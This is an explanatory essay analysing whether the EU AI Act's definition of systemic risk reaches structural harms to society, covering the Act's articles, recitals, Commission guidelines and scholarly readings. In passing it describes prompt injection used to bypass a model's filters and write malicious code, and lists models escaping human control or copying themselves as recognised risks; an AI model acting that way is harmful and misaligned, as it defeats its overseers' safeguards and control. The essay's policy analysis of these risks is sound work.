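# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act: does it cover harms to society that are neither safety nor security problems?

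## What kinds of AI harm are neither safety nor security problems?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns products that use AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate part concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products like ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The makers of the most capable models have extra duties because legislators judged that these models may pose "systemic risk". The Act defines that term to include negative effects on "the society as a whole", according to the text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

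The Act's definition of systemic risk could cover many harms to society, such as a trade that no longer trains beginners or a country whose hospitals all rely on one supplier. Officials mostly give other kinds of examples. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission mentions chemical and biological attacks, large cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. It is an open question whether the Act enforceably covers slower, more diffuse harms, and it helps to first distinguish them from the safety and security harms that AI policy usually deals with.

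### Safety and security

The usual distinction between safety and security is based on intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as an AI system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In its example of a safety failure, a user relies on wrong medical advice that a chatbot gave because of limits in its training data. In its security example, an attacker uses prompt injection, text crafted to override a model's instructions, to bypass the model's filters and make it write malicious code.

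Safety and security problems call for different tools, which Lin and colleagues illustrate with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, will reveal accidental corruption. It won't reveal deliberate tampering, because an attacker can compute a new checksum to match the altered message. To protect against tampering, the sender needs cryptography and a secret key.

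Definitions of AI safety and security vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts malicious use under safety and reserves "security" for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam emails is therefore a safety problem under its definitions. A plainer convention, and a more useful one for analysing the Act, uses "safety" for harm from a model's own failures and "security" for harm from attackers, whether they use the model against others or steal or sabotage the model itself. Under either convention, an investigator can look for a failure or for a person who intended harm.

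Suppose that every publisher in a country replaces its junior copywriters with a chatbot. The chatbot works well, nobody attacks it, and each publisher's decision is defensible. Fifteen years later, the trade is short of experienced editors because no one trained any. This is a structural harm, a term the Act does not use. Structural harms arise from many ordinary uses of AI, or from how AI changes institutions and markets, with no single accident or attacker behind them.

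### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea that some AI harms are neither safety nor security problems entered AI policy largely through a short article on the website Lawfare, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). By 2019, analysts usually sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention, and therefore remedies, to the last step in a causal chain, the careless engineer or the criminal who had access. They proposed asking whether the risk would fall if that one person behaved differently, and argued that in many situations it would stay about the same. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

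Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this pushed governments that were acting largely defensively into a general war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as intended, and nobody had misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's longest AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI. They also listed less dramatic mechanisms that matter more for the Act. AI could create monopolies by favouring large companies, displace workers by making capital a cheaper substitute for labour, and erode privacy by making personal data easier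 to collect and sell.

Circumstances also influence how people build and use AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person in an accident that had structural causes. Investigators established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, while the unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

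In the 2019 article, "structural" describes a way of looking at causes that can apply to almost any harm. Later writers made it a separate category of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and limits them to harms that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The paper mostly sets this category aside because it is much bigger than the others and each risk in it often needs its own approach. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but it leaves the work to others, presumably governments.

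### Why structural harms are hard to regulate

Regulators prefer to deal with events, because an event has a date and a place and can be reported. The Act's reporting duties apply to a "serious incident", defined as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads to, for instance, a death, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to the environment. The list of consequences is broad, but an incident or malfunction must still lead to them, and a slow fall in the hiring of graduates involves no such event.

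The copywriting example also has no culprit. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of harms from AI to whole societies, first sorts cases by whether an identifiable group is primarily accountable for the technology. It classes cases without such a group as "diffusion of responsibility" and compares them to the tragedy of the commons, in which many people each take a little too much from a shared resource. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same diagnosis and adds that traditional accountability frameworks become inadequate. A law like the AI Act places its duties on particular companies, and every company in the copywriting example could show that it had done nothing wrong.

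The effect on any one person may also be slight. The Commission makes the related point that even an error rate of 0.1% in facial recognition matters when police apply the technology to crowds. In a station with 200,000 passengers a day, that rate would mean 200 wrong results daily, though each passenger's chance of a wrong result would be only one in a thousand. Individual rights are poorly suited to such harms. According to *Beyond the Individual*, an earlier article excerpted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a societal harm may well affect a human right without a one-to-one relationship between the two, and the scale and interplay of the networks involved can make the cause "virtually impossible" to identify. A rejected applicant can complain about her own rejection, but it is much less clear who can complain when a whole industry has begun to reject the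 same sort of people.

Law can still address structural harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts routinely alter structural pressures through regulation and liability rules that bind all competitors at once. They see regulators' lack of resources and competence as the biggest practical obstacle.

### Six harms that test the Act

Six harms recur in the debate and make good test cases.

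- Many employers may screen applicants with tools built on one model, so that a single bias follows people from one application to the next; Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe such errors spreading across hiring, lending and content moderation.
- Chatbots and AI summaries in search engines may put out false statements in such volume that public information gets worse, even where each error is trivial.
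- People may come to depend emotionally on chatbots: companion apps have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report signs of increased loneliness in a small share of them.
- Businesses and public bodies may come to depend on a few providers, a development that Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, link to centralised power and ideological sameness.
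- Employers may stop hiring beginners, and Bengio and colleagues find early signs of this in some occupations, such as writing, though no effect on overall employment.
- The energy that companies use to train and run models may damage the environment.

The first two harms, bias and falsehood, begin with a model getting something wrong. Lin and colleagues treat bias as a safety matter, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought single companies or countries could handle accidental algorithmic bias. The hiring case is structural, however, because the shared model repeats one flaw in hundreds of places and leaves applicants with no alternative. The other four harms can occur even when the model works as intended. A companion app that users cannot stop using may be a commercial success, and a provider can become indispensable by being better than its rivals. A law that grew out of product regulation would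 probably handle bias and falsehood better than these four harms.

Experts also disagree on which harms an assessment of advanced AI should cover. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics but kept labour markets and human autonomy. They wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the wider concerns to efforts such as a United Nations scientific panel.

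### The AI Act in outline

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A model is a component that becomes an AI system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface (recital 97, quoted by the European Commission). For example, one company might train a general-purpose model, a software firm might build a CV-screening tool on it, and five hundred employers might buy the tool. The first company is the provider of a model, the software firm is the provider of a system, and the employers are "deployers", the Act's word for organisations that use a system in their work.

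The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level consists of prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition at work. The latest amendment added a ninth, a ban from December 2026 on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The second level is high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring. Before selling one, providers must manage its risks, use sufficiently representative data, and arrange for human oversight. The third level carries only transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems, which the Commission estimated, when it drafted the law, would make up 85% of the total.

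The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), delayed them from their original start date of 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

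These levels depend on what a system is for, which limits how well they address structural harm. The software firm must check its own screening tool for bias, but it has no reason to look at other tools built on the same model. Under the transparency duties, a companion app must tell users that the companion is a machine, which most of them already know. No level depends on how many businesses rely on one supplier or how many junior jobs disappear.

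The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, since a model with many uses has no single purpose to classify. All providers of such models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. This is the most promising part of the Act for addressing structural harm, because it requires a company to consider what its model may do across all the products built on it.

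The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories who abide by the Code enjoy a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume they comply unless someone shows otherwise. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge states in *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) that they do not. The Act supports the blog, because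 it attaches that presumption to formal European standards, while the Code is only a means of showing compliance.

### Is systemic risk a third category?

Several well-known classifications of AI risk have three categories, the last called "systemic". Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* divides them into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Readers who know this literature will naturally take "systemic risk" in the Act to mean roughly the same as structural harm.

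Bengio and colleagues warn readers that the Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently. In their glossary, systemic risks arise from changes in human behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the two definitions are nearly opposite on this point. The loss of junior jobs is an obvious systemic risk under the glossary's definition but may not qualify under the Act's.

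Treating the Act's systemic risk as a third category beside safety and security is therefore an interpretation. It has some support in the text, which lists fundamental rights and society as a whole separately from safety and public security, and legislators presumably included the extra terms for a reason. But the Act never uses the label, and the Code offers little support for this reading. Its "Transparency" and "Copyright" chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the only chapter for models with systemic risk, as the European Commission describes it, is titled "Safety and Security".

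## What must a risk be to count as systemic under the Act?

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk in one long sentence. As the European Commission reproduces it, the sentence sets four conditions:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market.
- That impact must come either from the models' reach or from harm, whether actual or "reasonably foreseeable", to at least one of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
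- The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

A risk must meet all four conditions, so even a large, well-documented harm to society may not count as a systemic risk under the Act. Most of the legal debate concerns the first two conditions.

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) has not changed since 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI altered other definitions in Article 3, such as "safety component". But *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no edits to the definition of systemic risk or to the two definitions it depends on, "risk" and "high-impact capabilities".

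### The parts of the definition

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a systemic risk must involve harm and can be greater or smaller. The Act does not specify how to combine probability and severity (engineers often multiply them) or how to add up small harms to many people. In the copywriting example, the trade may be almost certain to lose its junior posts, while the harm to any single graduate is modest. Whether the overall harm is severe depends on how one adds up the losses.

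In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says that a provider cannot escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to safeguards it has built or plans to build, because the risk is still there for the provider to assess and mitigate. The Commission thus rejects the argument of Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, who suggest that a highly capable model with near-perfect guardrails might present no systemic risk.

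Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Despite the name, the definition does not require any impact. In its guidelines, the Commission expects this benchmark to change as models improve. The Act uses "high-impact" to describe the source of a risk and "significant impact" to describe its effect. Theodoros Karathanasis, whose 2025 paper is the subject of Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, thinks these overlapping terms create confusion about where a risk must originate and how far its effects must extend.

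"The society as a whole" is the broadest of the five protected interests, and the Act does not define it. The list omits the environment, but Article 1 describes the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter as "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection", so a lawyer could argue that environmental harm counts as harm to fundamental rights. The words "reasonably foreseeable" mean that a provider must take foreseeable harms into account before they happen.

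The Act joins reach and negative effects with "or", so a risk can qualify through either. A risk that qualifies through reach must still involve harm, because every risk does, but on a literal reading the harm need not be to one of the five interests. A country's reliance on one supplier might qualify through reach even if nobody could show an effect on health or rights.

The "value chain" runs from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the organisations and people who use those products. Article 3(68) defines a "downstream provider" to include a company that builds a product on its own model, so a developer's own chatbot is presumably part of the chain. The spreading condition fits harms that are passed on with the model, such as a bias that reaches five hundred employers through one screening tool. It fits the copywriting case less well, because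 what spreads there is the use of a working product, and each publisher makes its own decision to stop hiring.

### What recital 110 adds

EU laws open with numbered recitals that explain their purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article or add a rule. Recital 110, which the European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives in full, contains examples of systemic risk and is the best evidence that the legislators were thinking of more than weapons and hacking. The examples, which are expressly not exhaustive, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes and economic security, and the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

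A second list in the recital covers risks that "international approaches" have identified so far. It begins with misuse, loss of control, chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks, then adds harmful bias with risks to "individuals, communities or societies", disinformation, harm to privacy, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or field of activity. The recital thus includes two of the six test cases, biased hiring and false information, almost by name. Dependence on a few providers could come under economic security. The recital does not mention emotional dependence, the loss of junior jobs or energy use.

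The recital lists its examples as risks that models "could" pose, so a provider or regulator who relies on one must still show that the particular risk meets the conditions in Article 3(65). Discriminatory content, for example, is a possible systemic risk, but a given case might fail the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

### Three readings of "specific"

According to *AI Act Documents*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter regard the specificity requirement as the "core component" of the definition. Hacker and colleagues set out three readings of what it means for a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities.

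On the category reading, a type of risk counts as systemic only if it is absent from less advanced models. Help with cyberattacks, disinformation, discrimination or bioterrorism would not count, because older models can already give some. Almost no risks would qualify, though models that copy themselves, which recital 110 mentions, might do so until less advanced models could also copy themselves.

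Under the risk-level reading, a risk counts if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. For example, an older model might repeat what a textbook says about a pathogen, while a frontier model might help an attacker through the difficult steps in the laboratory. The type of risk is the same, but it qualifies because its level is much higher in the frontier model. A risk whose level is roughly the same in old and new models does not qualify, however high that level is.

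Under the shared-capability reading, which is the broadest, a risk counts as systemic if it arises from any capability that the most advanced models have, even one that many other models share, such as writing text or generating images. Hallucinations (a model's confident false statements) and large-scale discrimination could then be systemic risks without proof that newer models make them worse.

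Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but they conclude that the risk-level reading prevails. It fits Article 3(2), which treats risk as a matter of degree, and recital 110, which says that systemic risks increase with model capabilities. They make three points against the shared-capability reading. First, the Code describes the relevant capabilities narrowly, with examples such as cyber offence. Second, the Commission's guidelines, as they understand them, treat high-impact capabilities as found only in the most advanced models. Third, Article 51, which classifies models as having systemic risk, measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough.

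Hacker and colleagues convincingly reject the category reading, which would exclude most of the dangers that recital 110 names. Their case against the shared-capability reading is uneven. The Code is voluntary, so it is weak evidence of what the Act means. The guidelines carry more weight in practice because the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The passages that Hacker and colleagues cite explain how a provider can show that its model falls short of the frontier, but do not discuss text generation. An earlier paragraph of the guidelines supports their case better, since it describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

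Article 51 provides the strongest argument for the risk-level reading, which is the better one on the present wording. If fluent writing were a high-impact capability, nearly every general-purpose language model would have one, and the class of models with systemic risk would include almost all of them. A defender of the shared-capability reading could reply that Article 51 classifies models while Article 3(65) classifies risks, so once a model is in the class, every risk from its abilities should count. But both articles use the same defined term, and it would be odd for "high-impact capabilities" to mean frontier performance in one and any common skill in the other.

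Hacker and colleagues require a "significant" increase in risk over less advanced models, but do not say how large the increase must be or which model should serve as the baseline. The choice of baseline matters because many risks will show a large increase over a small model from 2022, but few will over last year's best model.

They also point to a "moving target problem". As better models appear, a former frontier model can drop out of the category even though people use it in the same way and its risks have not changed. A risk can drop out too. Suppose a new model makes it much easier to produce convincing false reviews, and within a year a dozen cheaper models do it equally well. The newest models then add no more of this risk than ordinary ones, so it stops being specific to the frontier just when it has become most common. This matters a lot for structural harms, which tend to arise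 once a technology is cheap and ordinary.

### When a better model causes more errors

Recital 110 links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. An invented example shows why it matters whether reach counts towards specificity. An older model that gives 10 million answers a day and gets 10% of them wrong makes 1 million errors a day. A newer model that gives 500 million answers a day and gets 4% of them wrong makes 20 million, despite its lower error rate.

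The whole increase in errors comes from volume. The newer model answers fifty times as many questions at 0.4 times the error rate, so it makes 20 times as many errors. The older model would have made 50 million errors on the same 500 million questions, so the newer model's greater capability prevented 30 million. On that comparison, the added harm is specific to the model's reach.

A good reply is that people ask the newer model 500 million questions a day because it is better than the older one, so a harm that results from its popularity also results indirectly from its capabilities. Hacker and colleagues reason similarly when they apply the definition to discrimination, counting the wider use of advanced models, and users' greater trust in them, towards specificity. According to the DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, an EU court has also interpreted "systemic" in the Digital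 Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as referring to large-scale effects and not to a risk's origin in a system.

However, if reach could make a risk specific to a model's capabilities, the specificity requirement would exclude very little when a model is popular. Article 3(65) already mentions reach as one of the ways a risk can have an impact on the market. A model can also be popular for reasons other than its capabilities, such as a low price or being the default assistant on new phones. The ruling on the Digital Services Act is of limited help because that law does not define systemic risk, whereas the AI Act's definition expressly includes the risk's source.

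A fair test is to imagine a less capable model in the same commercial position and ask whether the harm would be smaller. In the example it would be larger, so the harm seems to come from distribution. In other cases the harm would be smaller. Suppose the newer model writes more persuasively, so users act on 20% of its wrong answers but only 5% of the older model's. Out of every 1,000 answers, the older model gets 100 wrong and users act on 5 of them, while the newer model gets 40 wrong and users act on 8. The newer model then poses more risk per answer because of a capability, its persuasiveness. At these error rates, that is true whenever users are more than two and a half times as likely to act on the newer model's mistakes.

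The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to *capabilities*, but the Commission's guidelines at one point refer to risks specific to the most advanced *models*. The guidelines' wording would cover more structural harms. For example, a harm that arises only because hundreds of millions of people use one frontier model could be specific to that model without being specific to anything it can do. Nothing suggests that the Commission intended this difference.

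### What is the "Union market"?

The requirement of a significant impact on the Union market seems out of place in a definition that also mentions society as a whole. Hacker and colleagues trace the requirement to the Act's roots in product regulation and to its legal basis. The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market.

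On a narrow reading, "significant impact on the Union market" refers only to commercial effects. Hacker and colleagues call this reading outdated. Discrimination violates people's dignity whether or not it appears in economic figures, and false statements that damage a person's reputation or public debate may never appear in them. A provider that took the narrow reading could defensibly leave such harms out of its assessment.

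Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, on which the Union market is a legal order. Scholars since the economic historian Karl Polanyi have stressed that law and institutions make markets, and the EU's market operates under constitutional rules that include fundamental rights. A serious and widespread violation of rights would then itself be an impact on the market. Article 1 supports this reading because the Act's aims include the protection of fundamental rights. So does Article 3(65), under which negative effects on fundamental rights can cause an impact on the market. Hacker and colleagues admit that this wording is not conclusive, because it still seems to require a separate effect on the market.

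Courts prefer readings that give every phrase a function, and the broad reading could still give one to "significant impact on the Union market". The phrase could serve as a test of size and place, because the impact must be significant and must occur in the Union. That function is modest but sensible for an EU law. It is a possible answer to the objection that if harm to rights is already an impact on the market, the legislators need not have mentioned the market.

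The choice between the two readings probably matters less than the specificity requirement, because most large harms have economic effects. Hacker and colleagues note that biased hiring tools stop employers and workers from finding the best match, and that biased credit scoring keeps capital from the groups it disfavours. A company would struggle to deny a market impact in those cases. A market impact is harder to show for emotional dependence on chatbots, because the main harm is loneliness and the chatbots may sell very well.

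### A stand-in for uncertainty

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, makes a more basic criticism of the definition, arguing that "systemic risk" is a proxy for not knowing what general-purpose models will do rather than a kind of risk. Legislators added the concept late, after ChatGPT's release disrupted a draft built around products with fixed uses. In finance the term rests on well-documented crises, but Carey writes that the risks from AI models are speculative and diffuse, and that lawmakers had to act before anyone could measure them.

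Carey thinks the result is uncertainty built into the law itself. The definition of high-impact capabilities is "recursive", because it refers only to whatever the best models can do at the time. The accompanying computing threshold is based on past models, so it gives companies little guidance about future ones. Carey borrows a phrase from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who wrote of "empty" formulas that leave every decision open while giving the impression that something is happening. Under the Act, those decisions fall largely to the companies that build the models and the people who draft codes of practice. Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure technically, which would put fundamental rights at a disadvantage.

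Part of Carey's criticism is overstated. Carey describes high-impact capabilities as those higher than what exists now, but Article 3(64) also covers capabilities that match today's best. Anyone with good benchmark results can make that comparison at a given date. The definition is relative but not empty, and the five protected interests and the spreading condition give it some further content. Carey's criticism is more persuasive for "the society as a whole", for which there is no benchmark.

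The usual defence of an open term is that it lets the law adapt. The Court of Justice has accepted, in cases about media and platforms, that legislators may need open wording to keep pace with changing circumstances. A list of AI harms from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, would have missed much of what people now worry about.

One of Carey's examples supports this defence. The EU once protected fish stocks by regulating the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Experts later questioned the rule because removing the larger fish left a poorer genetic stock. The law had fixed a scientific opinion too precisely. Carey accepts that detailed rules also fail when the future is unpredictable, and does not argue against regulating the models.

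The defence works only partly for structural harms. The phrase "the society as a whole" can cover a harm that nobody foresaw in 2024. The specificity requirement also adapts, but it tracks the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a harm can fall outside the definition even as it grows.

Open wording also favours whoever makes the first judgement, in this case the provider. The summary of Karathanasis's paper suggests that providers may accept that a risk is significant but argue that it is not "systemic". Lawyers could disagree in good faith about many such arguments. Christoph Winter, who edits a commentary on this part of the Act, says in Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of its most consequential provisions allow "more than one reasonable interpretation".

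The vagueness of "systemic risk" also raises a democratic concern. Hacker and colleagues cite the legal scholar Palumbo, who asks how much political discretion the concept gives, and to whom. Whether the slow disappearance of junior jobs harms society as a whole is more a political question than a technical one. A parliament would normally decide it, but the Act leaves at least the initial judgement to a company's risk team.

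### Proposals to rewrite the definition

Hacker and colleagues want legislators to remove both disputed conditions. They would delete the reference to the Union market from Article 3(65) because they think the remaining conditions, including negative effects on the five interests, are sufficient to filter risks. They would also stop limiting systemic risk to the most advanced models. They point out that older and smaller models have also caused serious harm, such as image generators that produce fake nude pictures of real people.

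Their proposal would separate two questions that the Act combines: what a systemic risk is, and which companies must address it. Legislators could still limit the extra duties to models above a certain computing power or benchmark score, models released after a certain date, or companies above a certain size, so not every small developer would take on the duties of the largest. Those limits would be explicit policy choices, made to spare small firms or concentrate enforcement, and would no longer imply that other models are harmless.

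This is clearly more logical, and it would resolve the example of the two models. The 20 million errors could count as a systemic risk because of their scale and effect, regardless of whether capability or reach had caused them. But the change would do little to answer Carey. With fixed thresholds, a company would know whether it has duties but not which harms to society it must look for, and without the specificity requirement it would have many more harms to consider. A definition broad enough to include every structural harm would need another way to decide which ones matter most.

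Deleting words from Article 3(65) would take another amending law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted only weeks after Hacker and colleagues presented their paper in June 2026, left those words unchanged. For the market condition, Hacker and colleagues also propose the quicker remedy of guidelines stating that an impact on the Union market includes effects on fundamental rights. The Commission could issue these itself, as it did its 2025 guidelines, but they would not bind the Court.

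## Which models does the category reach, and who decides?

The Act's rules on systemic risk apply to a risk only if it comes from a model in the class defined by Article 51. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model can enter this class in two ways. It belongs automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate an individual model if it finds "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to that standard. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

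### The automatic route

The Act does not name the benchmarks that show high-impact capabilities, but it presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). This total, called training compute, includes generating synthetic data and fine-tuning the model as well as the main training run, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page.

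In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but providers can estimate it early and fairly easily. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that this deadline may fall before training ends. One weakness, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that regulators depend on figures the companies report themselves.

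A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations can still qualify if it performs as well as the best models, perhaps because its developer trained it on a stronger model's answers. Its provider has the same duty to notify, but has no numerical threshold for knowing when that duty applies.

A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. The provider bears the burden of proving that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of "its specific characteristics". Since the Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, the strongest case is probably a model that was trained with a lot of compute but has mediocre capabilities. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

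Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot easily check which models carry the extra duties or whether the Commission has ever designated any model.

### Designation and reach

For designation, the Commission must take into account seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

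- the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
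- whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Unless the provider rebuts the presumption, it settles one criterion in what recital 111 calls an "overall assessment", but it does not by itself put the model in the class. The Act gives the criteria no weights. For models that power AI agents, the European Commission has said in a preliminary view that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". If one criterion can be decisive, reach presumably could be too.

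The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment six months or more after the designation, but must give new reasons. The Commission decides whether to reassess the model.

### Two invented models

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is in the category automatically, even if its developer sells it only to forty research laboratories. Having few customers is unlikely to get it out, because the definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to health or security as well as reach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may even cover models that companies never release publicly. Covering models with so few users makes sense for weapons, since one dangerous customer is enough, but less sense for structural harm, which forty laboratories could hardly cause.

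Suppose 4,000 software firms build hiring tools on a model trained with 10^24 operations, well behind the best models, and 300,000 employers use those tools. If the model tends to underrate applicants with career gaps, the effect could reach much of the labour market. But its provider would have no duty to notify anyone, and the systemic-risk duties would apply only if the Commission designated the model.

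The Commission would first have to find that this is a general-purpose model, which is easy because its guidelines generally treat a model as one if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission would then have to establish the model's reach. If only the software firms count as registered business users, the model has 4,000, too few for the presumption of high impact. The employers are the software firms' customers, and Annex XIII does not specify whether they count. If the provider put the model online for anyone to download, it may have no registered users. Rejected applicants do not count under either reach criterion, because they never use the model. The Commission could still find a high impact without the presumption, but it would have to gather the evidence.

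It is less clear whether reach alone is enough when a model's capabilities are modest. Recital 111 suggests that it is, since it treats a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the same sentence begins by saying that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. Article 52 also has the Commission designate models "as presenting systemic risks", so the definition of systemic risk applies. That definition requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a modest model lacks.

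The reading that allows the Commission to designate a model because of its reach is probably better, since otherwise the words "or an impact" in Article 51 and two of the seven criteria would have very little effect. But under this reading, the provider of a designated model would have to assess its systemic risks and could reply that biased hiring does not meet the definition of one. The Commission would then have designated the model without getting an assessment of the harm that led it to act.

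### ESM3, a real borderline case

One dispute about the edge of the category concerns ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version is free to download. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that ESM3's providers should have the extra duties but currently do not.

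They are concerned about biological weapons. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing, building, learning from tests, and weaponising. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they did not test them. Other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real risk.

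Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training compute at about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences in its criteria for designation, but only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk, and ESM3 neither reads nor writes human language. Under the Commission's guidelines, the usual test for a general-purpose model includes the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose. The Act itself is less clear. It requires a "wide range of distinct tasks" without specifying whether many tasks within protein science are enough, and even the smallest ESM3 has more than the billion parameters that recital 98 treats as a sign of generality.

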